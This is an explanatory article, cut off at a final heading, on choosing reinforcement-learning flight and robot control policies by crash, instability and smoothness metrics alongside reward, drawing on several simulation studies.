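# Selecting reinforcement-learning control policies by safety criteria rather than reward alone

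## How a control policy is learned, tested and chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to produce controllers for aircraft, drones and robots. Training produces a policy, which is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into control commands. It usually produces more than one. An engineer training a flight controller may end up with hundreds of policies that all fly the aircraft to some degree, and someone must then choose which one to use on the vehicle. Engineers commonly keep the one with the highest score. Depending on what the score includes and how many flights it is based on, that policy may or may not also be the one that crashes least, stays furthest from the aircraft's limits and moves the control surfaces gently.

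### The control loop

One example task is holding an aircraft's pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the angle of bank) at commanded angles. The controller moves three surfaces. The elevator on the tail mainly changes pitch, and the ailerons on the wings mainly change roll. The rudder on the fin turns the nose left or right to keep sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side, near zero. The effects of these surfaces overlap, so the controller has to coordinate them.

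Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for this task on a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, using a model that engineers had checked against real flight data. The policy receives seven numbers 100 times a second: the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, the three rates of rotation, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). These numbers are the part of the state that the policy can observe; the full model also tracks airspeed, altitude and position. The policy then outputs an action, which consists of deflection angles for the elevator, aileron and rudder, each limited to 10° either way. A separate automatic throttle controls thrust. The simulator computes the aircraft's motion over the next hundredth of a second, and the loop repeats.

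After each step the simulator also computes a reward, a single number that grades the step. In this task the reward is never positive:

r = −⅓ ( |6e₁/π| + |6e₂/π| + |24e₃/π| )

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip in radians, and each term is capped at 1. Below that cap, each degree of pitch or roll error lowers the reward by 1/90 per step, and each degree of sideslip error lowers it by four times as much. The reward for a step ranges from −1 to 0, with 0 for perfect tracking.

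An episode is one run from a starting state until the task is completed, time runs out or there is a crash. Gavra and van Kampen's training episodes start in level flight at 90 metres per second and 2,000 metres, and last at most 20 seconds, or 2,000 steps. The commanded angles change at random within limits of 25° for pitch and 45° for roll. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards during training, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is just below 1. With their γ of 0.99, a reward one second (100 steps) ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead has less than 1%.

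The return from a single episode depends on chance, through the commands and, in other set-ups, the wind or the starting attitude. Engineers therefore usually measure a policy by its expected return, which in practice they estimate by averaging the return over the episodes they run.

Average return can hide rare crashes. Gavra and van Kampen penalise a crash in proportion to the time left in the episode, at 20 points per lost step if time is measured in control steps. A crash halfway through then loses 20,000 points, ten times the maximum penalty for flying badly throughout an episode. Yet a policy that crashes this way once in a thousand episodes has the same average return as one that never crashes but holds pitch 0.9° less accurately throughout, because each loses 20 points on average.

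### How training raises the return

A policy begins with random weights and flies badly. Actor-critic methods, the most common in this field, improve it with the help of a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. The simulator runs the flight and records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. The training program adjusts the critic's predictions to fit these records, then shifts the policy's weights slightly in the direction that the critic predicts will raise the return, and the cycle repeats. The actions must include some randomness throughout training, because a policy that always did the same thing would never generate evidence about alternatives.

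Gavra and van Kampen took about 200 minutes on eight processor cores to run a million training steps, equivalent to 2.8 hours of flight. Training takes place in simulation mainly because no one would fly a real Citation for even that long with a half-trained network at the controls.

Studies of flight control often use three algorithms. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy that draws its actions from a probability distribution, and rewards the policy for keeping that distribution wide so that it keeps exploring. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from flights by the current policy, or one very close to it, and clips each update so that the new policy stays near the old one.

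All three have produced working attitude controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to bring a simulated fixed-wing drone to commanded roll, pitch and airspeed. The policy settled on the command from more starting conditions than a PID controller, the standard autopilot design, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a SAC policy learned in simulation and then flew a real drone about as well as the drone's existing PID autopilot. The policy transferred to the real drone only once the simulation included a substantial actuator delay and a variety of aircraft dynamics.

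### Where the candidates come from

None of these algorithms improves a policy steadily. Gavra and van Kampen saw the return of their TD3 policies climb quickly and then drop without warning, more than once. Each update relies on an imperfect prediction made from limited data, and the data change as the policy changes, so a later policy can be worse than an earlier one. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at successive moments of training. A run of a million steps with a copy saved every ten thousand produces a hundred checkpoints.

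Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far the current policy in a training run falls below the best so far. They ran PPO thirty times on each of seven standard simulated tasks, mostly walking robots, and scored each run's policies from 500 starting states. On their scale, 0 means the current policy is the best so far, and 1 means it is no better than the run's average up to then. The median was 0.02 on a simple lunar-lander task and 0.44 on a two-legged walker, so checkpoints were needed mainly on the harder tasks.

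Even after return has levelled off, checkpoints can differ in ways that return does not measure. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) trained policies to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and had to choose among checkpoints by how they drove. To find an aggressive driver, it discarded the slowest quarter and every policy with fewer than seven overtaking attempts, then took the most aggressive of the rest.

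Another source is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the network's initial weights. Two runs on the same task with different seeds can arrive at different techniques. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies for inserting a peg in a hole, some of which learned to reorient the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation, but it needed exact timing and tended to fail on the real arm. The team trained several seeds, disturbed each policy's actions with random noise, and kept the policy that still succeeded most often. They report that this test correlated well with performance on the robot, but this is an observation about their own tasks, not a controlled comparison.

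Engineers also choose settings before training starts. Hyperparameters, such as the size of each update or the amount of exploratory noise, control how the policy learns. Engineers rarely know the right values in advance, so they try many. Reward weights define what counts as good behavior. Halving the crash penalty in the Citation task, or penalizing sideslip less, changes the problem slightly and leads to a different policy.

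Evolutionary methods are designed to produce many candidate policies. Gavra and van Kampen kept a population of 10 or 50 policies alongside one TD3 policy. In each generation, their program flew them all in simulation, ranked them by total reward, combined the best, altered others at random, and replaced the weakest. They repeated training with five seeds, which gives 255 final policies for the larger population, not counting checkpoints.

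### The usual way of choosing

Echevarrieta and colleagues found that popular software libraries choose a policy in three ways. Some return the last policy. Others keep the policy with the best average return over recent training episodes. The third and more careful method is to pause training at intervals, run the current policy on separate test episodes, and keep the policy with the highest average return. This method did best in their trials, with five test episodes per policy and about a fifth as much simulation as training itself. Compared with keeping the last policy, it chose the better policy in 66% of comparisons where return had fallen little from its peak, and in every comparison where return had fallen most.

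In all of these comparisons, "better" means higher average return. This convention is reasonable because average return is what training is designed to increase, recording it takes little or no extra work, and it puts every candidate on a single scale. If the reward covers everything the engineer cares about, no other measure is needed.

Some researchers depart slightly from this practice. *For SALE* (2023) describes choosing which checkpoint to keep by its worst episode, which favours policies that perform consistently over those that are excellent on most flights but terrible on a few. The worst episode is still the one with the lowest reward, however. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, treat the choice as a testing problem. Because a deployed policy may meet far too many conditions to test one by one, they propose a method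 for picking a small set of test cases that still identifies the good policies.

### Training, selection and approval

Training, selection and approval are separate steps, although a single script often performs the first two and people sometimes assume that the selected policy is approved. Training changes a policy's weights. Selection compares the available policies and picks the best one without changing its weights. Approval means deciding whether that policy is good enough to use, judged against a standard that does not depend on the other policies, so the process can end with no policy approved.

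Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, tested learned controllers on a simulated landing task. They froze ten PPO checkpoints, one after each million steps of training, and flew each on fresh episodes. A landing counted as safe only if position, speed, pitch and contact of both legs were all within limits. The standard was a 95% chance of a safe landing. A checkpoint passed once the probability that it met this standard, given its test results, reached 95%, and failed once that probability dropped to 5%. Each checkpoint flew at least 30 test landings and at most 100.

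Eight of the ten PPO checkpoints failed, those from 8 and 9 million steps almost as soon as the rules allowed. The other two, from 7 and 10 million steps, were still undecided after 100 landings. A SAC checkpoint passed after 74 landings. Any selection rule would still have returned a PPO checkpoint as the best, although none passed, so selection cannot replace approval. The simulation is two-dimensional and much simplified, and Jiang and Yang present their limits as illustrations, so the result provides little evidence about real landings.

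Jiang and Yang insist on fresh episodes because the policy that scores best out of fifty on a handful of test flights tends to have been lucky in those flights, so its score overstates how good it is.

A control policy for a crewed aircraft needs approval from a regulator, which requires more than a success rate. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers of flight software must trace each function to a documented requirement and show how the system behaves with failed equipment or bad sensor data. This is hard to do for a network that learned its behaviour from a reward. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended its draft guidance on artificial intelligence to reinforcement learning, but binding rules are further off. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial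 Intelligence for Aviation* notes that the agency's first proposed regulations cover other kinds of machine learning and leave reinforcement learning to a later extension. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that this proposal was still awaiting EASA's replies to public comments. Gavra and van Kampen call robustness in simulation "a valuable but insufficient step" towards control of a real aircraft.

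### Three views of where safety belongs

One view is that engineers should include safety in the reward, so that training favours policies that fly safely and the policy with the highest return is again the right one to pick. Another is that they should measure crashes, instability and rough control separately for each candidate and select on those measurements, with reward as only one consideration. A third is that they should restrict the controllers themselves, through their structure or through a component that overrides dangerous commands, so that every candidate is safe and engineers can choose among them by return.

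Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is whether reward and safety rank policies differently. If they produce the same ranking, measuring safety separately adds work without changing any decision. The second is how much testing a safety ranking needs. Good policies rarely crash, so a ranking based on twenty flights per policy may be mostly chance. The third is whether safety measured in simulation carries over to a real vehicle. All three approaches rely on a simulator or a mathematical model at some point, and an error in the model can invalidate a well-designed reward, a careful ranking or a proof.

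## How crashes, instability and rough control are measured

Selecting policies by safety requires a metric for each kind of unsafe flying, and the choice of metric can change which policy ranks best. The number of crashes counted depends on what ends an episode. "Instability" has at least four meanings. Smoothness can be calculated with several formulas, which sometimes rank the same controllers in opposite orders.

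### Crashes

The crash rate is the number of test episodes that end in a crash, c, divided by the number flown, n. The survival rate is the share of episodes that reach the time limit. The two rates add up to 1 only if every early ending counts as a crash, which is not the case if the simulator also stops an episode when the aircraft leaves the test area or finishes the task.

Both measures depend on episode length. Gavra and van Kampen trained on 20-second episodes and tested on 80-second ones. If a policy runs the same risk in every second of flight and crashes in 5% of 20-second episodes, it will crash in 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of 80-second episodes. Dividing crashes by hours flown removes this difference, giving about nine crashes per flight hour at either length. But an hourly rate does not show when the crashes happen. A policy that crashes only in the first seconds after taking control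 needs a different fix from one that drifts slowly until it crashes.

Time to failure, the time from the start of the episode to the crash, supplies that information. Averaging it over crashed episodes alone gives absurd results. A policy that crashes once in a thousand flights, after 2 seconds, would average 2 seconds, while one that crashes in every flight after 60 seconds would average 60. For an episode without a crash, the engineer knows only that the time to failure is longer than the time limit T. One solution is to count such an episode as T:

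mean time flown = (1/n) Σ min(tᵢ, T)

Here tᵢ is the time to failure in episode i. This average is good for telling bad policies apart but poor for comparing good ones, because nearly every flight of a good policy contributes the same value, T.

The number of crashes a study reports also depends on how it defines a crash. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation suite for comparing controllers of fixed-wing aircraft that fly near the ground. Its altitude episodes end when the aircraft touches the ground or stalls, which means the wing loses lift because it meets the air too steeply. The simulator registers a stall when the angle of attack passes 1.5 times the stalling angle or when airspeed falls below a threshold. A real aircraft that stalls with enough height can often recover, so a study that counted only ground contact would report fewer failures from the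 same flights. Including stalls gives more failures on which to compare policies, which helps when crashes are rare, but it also treats a brief stall at 100 metres the same as a dive into the ground.

### Surviving without doing the task

A policy can survive by flying steadily in the wrong place. El Hariry and colleagues therefore score each controller on more than survival:

- Acquisition is the share of episodes that survive and also reach the target and hold it within a set distance, 1 metre in the altitude task.
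- Root-mean-square error is √( (1/|W|) Σ eₜ² ), where eₜ is the tracking error at step t and W is the set of steps after the aircraft has settled. Squaring gives large errors more weight.
- Time in band is the share of scored time with the error inside the tolerance.
- Settling time is the earliest moment after which the error stays inside the tolerance.
- Overshoot is the furthest the aircraft goes past the target.

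None of these measures smoothness, although the reward for training includes a penalty on changes in the command.

They tested policies from PPO, SAC and TD3 against two controllers that involve no training. LQR (the linear quadratic regulator) calculates its commands from a linear model of the aircraft near steady flight. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) simulates many random command sequences at every step and averages them, giving more weight to those with low cost. The aircraft were the Airship V7, a prototype designed to fly close to the surface, and the Volantex Ranger, a small electric model aeroplane. Each altitude flight began 12 to 18 metres from the commanded height. Some of the results, with the learned policies averaged over training seeds, were:

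| Controller and aircraft | Survival | Acquisition | Altitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Airship V7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 m |
| SAC, Airship V7 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 3.5 m |
| MPPI, Airship V7 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 30.7 m |
| LQR, Airship V7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.1 m |
| LQR, Volantex Ranger | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.1 m |

On the Airship, SAC survived 83% of its episodes and acquired the target altitude in 50%, so in a third of all flights the aircraft stayed up without settling at the target. (El Hariry and colleagues put this share at half, which does not match the rates they report.) The gap between survival and acquisition was widest for MPPI. Its cost function had no term for vertical speed, so it flew through the target and overshot by 41.5 metres on average, yet 93% of its flights counted as survivals.

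### Survivor bias in tracking error

El Hariry and colleagues put survival before tracking error. They average errors only over runs that stayed inside the flight envelope, and leave the entry empty if none did. They reason, soundly, that once an aircraft has stalled or hit the ground, its distance from the target depends mostly on when the simulator stopped. But the average then covers a different set of flights for each controller, and the excluded flights tend to be the hardest.

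Suppose two policies each fly eight episodes in calm air and two in strong gusts, and both have an error of 1 metre in calm air. Policy A crashes in both gusty episodes, while policy B survives them with an error of 6 metres. If the average excludes crashed episodes, A's error is 1 metre and B's is 2 metres, so A looks twice as accurate.

Ranking by error would put the LQR controller first on the Ranger, with an error of 0.00014 metres, about a tenth of the best learned policy's, even though it failed in half its flights. A failure is harder to see in the results of the suite's second task, in which the controllers follow commands for bank angle, climb rate and airspeed through four manoeuvres. PPO was the only method to stay within tolerance on every manoeuvre with both aircraft, with bank errors of at most 2.28°. But one of the three PPO policies left the envelope during the weaving turn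 on the Airship, and the average for that manoeuvre covers only the other two.

Checking survival before average errors, as El Hariry and colleagues do, prevents the worst mistakes but does not make two policies' average errors comparable. An engineer can compare errors only on episodes that both policies survived, but this leaves out the hard ones. Giving every failed flight a fixed bad score requires a judgement about how bad a crash is. Measuring acquisition avoids both problems because a crashed flight counts as a failure, though it treats errors of 2 metres and 200 metres as equally bad.

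### Four meanings of instability

In control engineering, instability usually means that the vehicle oscillates and the oscillation does not die out. One way to measure this is to hold the command steady and compare successive peaks of the deviation on the same side, pₖ and pₖ₊₁:

δ = ln( pₖ / pₖ₊₁ )

A positive δ means the oscillation is dying out, zero means it continues at the same size, and a negative value means it is growing. Measuring δ requires clear peaks, which gusts and changing commands obscure. A neural network may also damp small disturbances and amplify large ones, so testing one disturbance size does not show how it handles others.

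Measuring survival alone can miss this kind of instability. In El Hariry and colleagues' circling manoeuvre with the Airship, TD3 settled into a limit cycle (a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size) and was within tolerance only 18% of the time. SAC's bank angle trembled around the commanded value, with a root-mean-square error of 13°. Yet neither method left the envelope in any manoeuvre.

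Departure from the flight envelope is a separate matter, since an aircraft can leave it in one smooth movement. The usual measure is the fraction of time spent outside the limits. Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, define it for a simulated drone as:

f = (1/N) Σ 1[ |n_z| > 6 or s > 0.98 ]

N is the number of samples in the flight, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. n_z is the load on the airframe as a multiple of the drone's weight, called the load factor, and s is how close the actuators are to their limits, with 1 meaning fully saturated. Samples from the first two seconds or below 5 metres never count as violations. Iscan and Temiz's conventional autopilot had an average f of 0.0048, or about 0.3 seconds of violations per minute of flight. The fraction doesn't distinguish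 harmless saturation from a load that breaks the wing, so they also report the highest load factor in each flight. Their simulation cuts off the load factor at 8, so a flight that would have reached 12 is recorded as 8.

Studies can classify the same event differently. *FALCON-S* counts a stall as a failed episode. Gavra and van Kampen set limits on angle of attack (11°, just before the stall) and roll (60°, beyond which their aircraft tended to enter an unstable spiral). They used these limits to steer training away from dangerous states and did not count crossing them as a crash.

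Researchers also call a policy unstable when its results vary from episode to episode. The standard measure is the standard deviation:

√( (1/(n−1)) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² )

where xᵢ is the result of episode i and x̄ is the average. A low value can mean consistently good or consistently terrible flying, and a high one may come from a few episodes. Iscan and Temiz compared two learned supervisors, which adjust the commands sent to an ordinary autopilot, on twenty scenarios. The average path errors were 88.8 and 44.8 metres, but both had a median of 0.80 metres. Two scenarios with strong wind account for 42 of the 44 metres between the averages. In those two, one supervisor ended up with errors of 493 and 620 metres, and the other with 57 and 215. For safety, those two flights matter more than the eighteen others, and neither the median nor the standard deviation identifies them. Listing the worst episodes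 does.

Some variation comes from the controller's randomness. El Hariry and colleagues used MPPI to fly the Airship through the same circle five times, and the bank error ranged from 0.8° to 18.5° because MPPI draws new random command sequences on each flight.

Variation between training runs reflects the training method. On the Airship, SAC's acquisition rate is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.41 across seeds, while PPO's is 1.00 with a standard deviation of zero. El Hariry and colleagues note that testing a single SAC policy could have placed SAC either above or below PPO. This variation matters to an engineer who is choosing an algorithm or planning to retrain later. It matters much less to someone choosing among finished policies, because a SAC policy that flies well is no more dangerous if another run of the same script produced one that flies badly.

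### Measuring smoothness from successive commands

Let uₖ be the command to one actuator at step k, and N the number of steps. The mean change between successive commands is:

(1/N) Σ |uₖ − uₖ₋₁|

Total variation is the same sum without the division by N, so it measures the total distance the command moves, up and down. If an elevator command oscillates with an amplitude of 1° at 1 Hz for 20 seconds, it moves 4° in each cycle, and the total variation is 80°. At 10 Hz it is about 800°. With 100 commands a second, the mean change per step is about 0.04° at 1 Hz and 0.4° at 10 Hz.

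Total variation grows with the length of the flight, so it allows a fair comparison only between flights of equal duration. Mean change per step avoids that problem but depends on the control rate. Sending the same slow movement as 200 commands a second instead of 100 halves the mean change. Dividing the mean change by the time step corrects this and gives a result in degrees per second.

Neither measure separates one large jump from many small ones. A single 10° step has a total variation of 10°, and so do twenty back-and-forth changes of half a degree. Summing the squares of the changes gives 100 for the jump and 5 for the small changes, which may be a better ranking when sudden loads matter most but a worse one when wear does. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), on policies for robots, also uses higher-order differences, which correspond to the acceleration and jerk of the command. It adds the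 standard deviation of the command within a short sliding window, because an average over the whole episode can hide a brief burst. For example, one second of violent shaking in an 80-second flight contributes only an eightieth of its intensity to the mean.

Iscan and Temiz's control-activity index adds up the squared positions of the actuators over time, so it measures how far they are deflected rather than how roughly they move. A rudder held still at a large angle scores badly, while a small, rapid tremble around zero scores well.

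### The spectral measure

Any sequence of commands can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates how large each one is. Gavra and van Kampen use this to give fast movements more weight than slow ones. Their measure is:

S_m = −(C/T) · √( (2/n) Σₐ Σₖ (1/n) |Aₐ[k]|² fₖ )

T is the flight duration in seconds, and n is the number of samples. Aₐ[k] is the Fourier component, at frequency fₖ, of the command to surface a, where a ranges over the three control surfaces. The index k runs from 1 to n/2, which corresponds to half the sampling rate, the highest frequency that sampled data can represent. Starting at 1 leaves out the constant component, so holding a surface at a fixed angle does not affect the score. The constant C is set to 10 to make the score comparable in size to the return.

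S_m is a roughness measure with a minus sign in front, so higher values mean smoother control and the best possible score is 0. This lets the program add S_m to the return when ranking policies. The earlier measure by Mysore and colleagues, on which S_m is based, has no minus sign, and lower scores are smoother. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses that version, so a reader comparing studies has to check the sign.

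The number of samples, n, is T multiplied by the sampling rate, or 2,000 for a 20-second flight at 100 Hz. Gavra and van Kampen's printed definition mistakenly divides T by the sampling rate, which would give 0.2.

With that correction, a single surface moving in a sine wave of amplitude B and frequency f scores:

S_m = −(C/T) · B · √(f/2)

A command that oscillates with an amplitude of 1° (0.0175 radians) for 20 seconds scores −0.0062 at 1 Hz and −0.0195 at 10 Hz. The 10 Hz command scores √10, or about 3.2, times rougher because roughness on this measure increases with the square root of frequency. Doubling the amplitude doubles the roughness. Mysore and colleagues' measure multiplies each amplitude by its frequency and takes no root, so the 10 Hz command scores ten times rougher, the same ratio as for total variation.

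Because the formula divides by T, scores from flights of different lengths cannot be compared. The same sine wave gives a score four times closer to zero over 80 seconds than over 20, although the aircraft flies in the same way. Gavra and van Kampen state the unit as radians times hertz, which does not match the printed formula. They also report scores between roughly −5 and −1,500, but with commands limited to 10° either way, the corrected formula cannot go below about −1.5 in a 20-second flight. Their software must have scaled the sum differently. One possible explanation is that it used 0.2 for n in the two divisions, which would multiply every score by 10,000. A constant factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the scores cannot be interpreted outside that study.

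All spectral scores include the movement that the task requires. A policy told to roll left and right every two seconds must move the ailerons at that rate, and Gavra and van Kampen warn that this movement cannot readily be subtracted from the score. They compare policies only on identical sequences of commanded angles.

A spectral measure and mean change can rank the same controllers in opposite orders. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) applied Mysore and colleagues' spectral measure and mean change to controllers that learn during a simulated flight. One had no penalty on changing its commands, and another had a mild penalty. For the control-surface commands, the unpenalised controller was 22 times rougher than the other by the spectral measure, but less than half as rough by mean change. Both moved their commands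 almost as fast as the actuator allowed, so an engineer would probably reject both, but a selection rule using either measure alone would rate one far better than the other.

Researchers should also state which signal they measure, because a control surface does not fully follow fast commands. In El Hariry and colleagues' model of a servo, the motor that moves a surface, a 1 Hz command moves the surface through 93% of the commanded amplitude, and a 10 Hz command moves it through 2.5%. Commands that look very different can therefore produce similar flights. Random exploration and sensor noise also affect measurements. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* scores policies without the random part of their actions, since engineers normally switch it off for deployment. Sensor noise remains on a real vehicle, and a policy that reacts strongly to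 small differences in its inputs will turn that noise into movement.

### Why smoothness is only indirect evidence of safety

Rough commands matter because they can damage the hardware. Constant reversals wear gears and bearings, and the current needed to keep reversing a motor heats it. A command that oscillates near the natural frequency of a wing or tail can also build up vibration in the structure. Gavra and van Kampen simulate the aircraft as a rigid body, which cannot bend, as do El Hariry and colleagues, so this vibration cannot cause a crash in their tests. A crash caused by a worn or overheated servo would not appear in a 20-second episode either, unless the simulator modelled wear and heat. Smoothness is a stand-in for these missing causes of failure. Its accuracy as a stand-in depends on the servo, the structure and the length of service, none of which is included in the formulas.

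A policy that never moves the controls gets the best possible smoothness score, but it would soon crash in rough air. A milder version of this problem occurred in the study of controllers that learn in flight. The controller with the strongest penalty on changes in the control-surface command had the best spectral score, but it responded sluggishly and missed the peaks of the commanded angle of attack. The resulting errors caused sudden corrections, so too strong a penalty could make the commands rougher again.

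*Athena-WBC* (2026) found a similar trade-off in humanoid robots that imitate recorded movements. Removing the smoothness penalties from the reward raised the success rate on movements absent from training, but it also raised the average change in command from 0.54 to 1.46 and command jerk from 0.49 to 2.01. The study does not consider the rougher policy fit for deployment, but the policy's extra successes show that the penalties suppressed some useful movement.

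Fast, large commands are right when delay does more harm than wear, such as when a gust hits close to the ground or a wing begins to drop. Gavra and van Kampen similarly note that a racing drone can accept noisy commands because its motors are easy to replace, while an aircraft with passengers or delicate instruments may give up some tracking accuracy for gentler control. An engineer can separate necessary movement from persistent trembling by scoring smoothness in steady flight and judging recoveries by whether they succeed.

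## The case for putting safety into the reward

Penalizing crashes and rough control in the reward, and then flying the policy with the highest return, makes the trade-off between safety and performance explicit. Anyone who chooses between a fast policy that crashes slightly more and a slow one that crashes slightly less is already weighing crashes against speed. A penalty in the reward states that weight and applies it equally to every candidate. It also pushes every training update towards gentle policies, whereas an engineer who looks at safety only afterwards can pick a gentle policy only if training happened to produce one. The same approach can handle a fixed limit on the crash rate. The engineer raises the crash penalty until the highest-scoring policy meets the limit, which will happen eventually if any candidate meets it.

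### Reward weights as exchange rates

Suppose a racing drone earns w_g points for each gate it flies through and loses w_c points if it crashes. If G is the average number of gates passed per episode and C is the crash rate, the average return is:

J = w_g·G − w_c·C

Policy A therefore has a higher return than policy B when:

G_A − G_B > (w_c / w_g) · (C_A − C_B)

The ratio w_c / w_g is the number of gates that make up for one crash. Multiplying both weights by ten scales the returns but doesn't change how the policies rank. If the ratio is four, a policy that crashes in 10% of its episodes earns a higher average return than one that never crashes, provided the first passes more than 0.4 extra gates per episode. A penalty for rough control adds another term and another ratio to the reward.

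Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, used a reward of this kind for racing drones. One of their policies receives the drone's exact motion and the positions of the next two gates. It earns up to 1 point per gate and loses 4 for a crash, so the direct penalty equals the most it can earn from four gates. Another policy, which flies mainly from a camera image, earns up to 4 points per gate, so the same penalty equals the most it can earn from one gate.

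A crash that ends the episode also costs the drone all the reward it would have gone on to collect. If a drone passes a gate every k steps and crashes just after one, with plenty of time left, this lost reward is:

V = w_g · γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

With a gate every 50 steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, V equals the reward for about 1.5 gates, so a crash loses the equivalent of 5.5 gates rather than four. Without discounting, a crash with 15 gates still to come loses the equivalent of 19. With the same weights, a crash therefore offsets fewer gates during training, when later rewards are discounted, than when an engineer compares total returns.

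A failure penalty can carry much more weight in the discounted return used for training than in the total return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) uses a failure penalty of 1,000 points, and its best total return is about 30,000. The policy receives at most 11 bonus points per step, which add up to no more than 1,100 at the discount factor of 0.99, however long the flight. The penalty is therefore nearly half of the discounted loss from failing in steady flight, but only about 3% of the loss in total return from failing early.

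Losing future reward by crashing deters a policy only when that reward would be positive. In Gavra and van Kampen's Citation task, every step scores zero or less, so without a crash penalty a policy could improve its total score by crashing early. Their penalty grows with the time remaining, which removes this incentive.

Comparing the crash penalty with the gate reward alone can also mislead, because other terms reward the same behaviour. Green and colleagues' drones also earn points for getting closer to the next gate, 1 per metre for the policy with exact motion data and up to 0.8 for the camera policy. If gates are 5 metres apart, flying to and through one earns about 6 points under the first policy and up to 8 under the second. The crash penalty then equals about two-thirds of a gate for the first policy and as little as half a gate for the second, so the apparent difference between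 four gates and one mostly disappears. Both penalties look low, since Green and colleagues note that a single crash at racing speed often destroys the drone.

The penalties for rough control differ much more, with a weight on abrupt thrust commands that is 500 times larger for the camera policy. Switching the thrust between zero and full at every step for 1,000 steps would lose the policy with exact motion data about 0.03 points and the camera policy about 13, which is more than the reward for passing three gates. This switching is not 500 times more harmful when a drone flies by camera. Engineers also choose weights to make training succeed and to help the policy transfer to a real drone. The return therefore includes penalties that nobody set as a judgement of value, which weakens the claim that the highest return identifies the right policy.

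### What the racing results support

Green and colleagues trained with PPO in 96 simulated environments at once and replaced a track when the policy's return on it stopped changing. They flew each policy 25 times on each of 40 tracks not used in training, and counted a run as a success if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing. The policy with exact motion data succeeded in 69.8% of runs and the camera policy in 60.8%. Environment as Policy, an earlier method that adjusts the training tracks as the policy improves, succeeded in 2.4%, and policies trained on a single track never succeeded.

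The new policy was fast as well as reliable. On the three well-known tracks that Environment as Policy could finish, the new policy's lap times were 38% shorter. Specialist policies, each flying the one track it had trained on, had lap times 14.5% shorter than the new policy's. On a real drone, the new policy completed all four tracks it attempted, and its laps took 6.6% longer on average than in simulation.

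These results show that a policy trained on one weighted reward can be fast and much less likely to crash than its predecessors, but they provide little evidence about how heavily to penalize a crash. Green and colleagues took the structure of their reward from Environment as Policy, so the jump from 2.4% to 69.8% probably came from the variety of training tracks. A crash penalty cannot teach a policy to handle turns that are absent from its training. Green and colleagues compared policies by success divided by lap time rather than by return, because the scale of the return differs from track to track.

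### When the reward leaves something out

The main objection to relying on return is that it ranks policies only on what the reward includes. Sayyed and colleagues, for example, used PPO to train a policy to bring a simulated F-18 out of a flat spin, in which the stalled aircraft turns like a disc as it falls. When the aircraft rotates faster than 0.17 radians per second (about 10° per second), the reward penalises the rotation. Below that speed, it mainly penalises error in angle of attack and gives bonuses for holding angle of attack, sideslip and bank within 1° of their targets.

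After 6,000 training episodes the policy stopped the spin and brought the angle of attack to its target, losing about 4,000 feet. But its commands to the control surfaces chattered, or switched rapidly back and forth. The reward penalised large deflections but not changes in deflection. Sayyed and colleagues attribute the chattering to this omission and suggest adding a term for such changes. They expect this to improve performance but make the reward more complex, though they did not retrain the policy to check.

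Adding a smoothness term to the reward is a fair response. The case shows a fault in one reward, and measuring safety separately is open to the same fault, since an engineer who never thinks to measure chattering will not select against it. Separate measurement also doesn't always have an advantage when the problem is discovered late. If some of the finished policies are smooth, an engineer can rescore all the recorded flights with the corrected reward as easily as with a new smoothness measure. If every policy chatters, the engineer has to train new ones under either approach.

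The difficulty lies in choosing the weight. Too small a weight leaves the chattering in place, and too large a one makes the policy sluggish. The right value depends on the other weights, and testing a value means training a policy. The reward for Green and colleagues' policy with exact motion data has eight coefficients. Fixing one as the unit leaves seven, and trying five values of each in every combination would take 78,125 training runs, or nearly 18 years at the two hours that each run took them. Engineers therefore rely on rules of thumb or on a guided search. (Some avoid the reward altogether and enforce smoothness through the training method or the network itself.)

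### Tuning by rules of thumb

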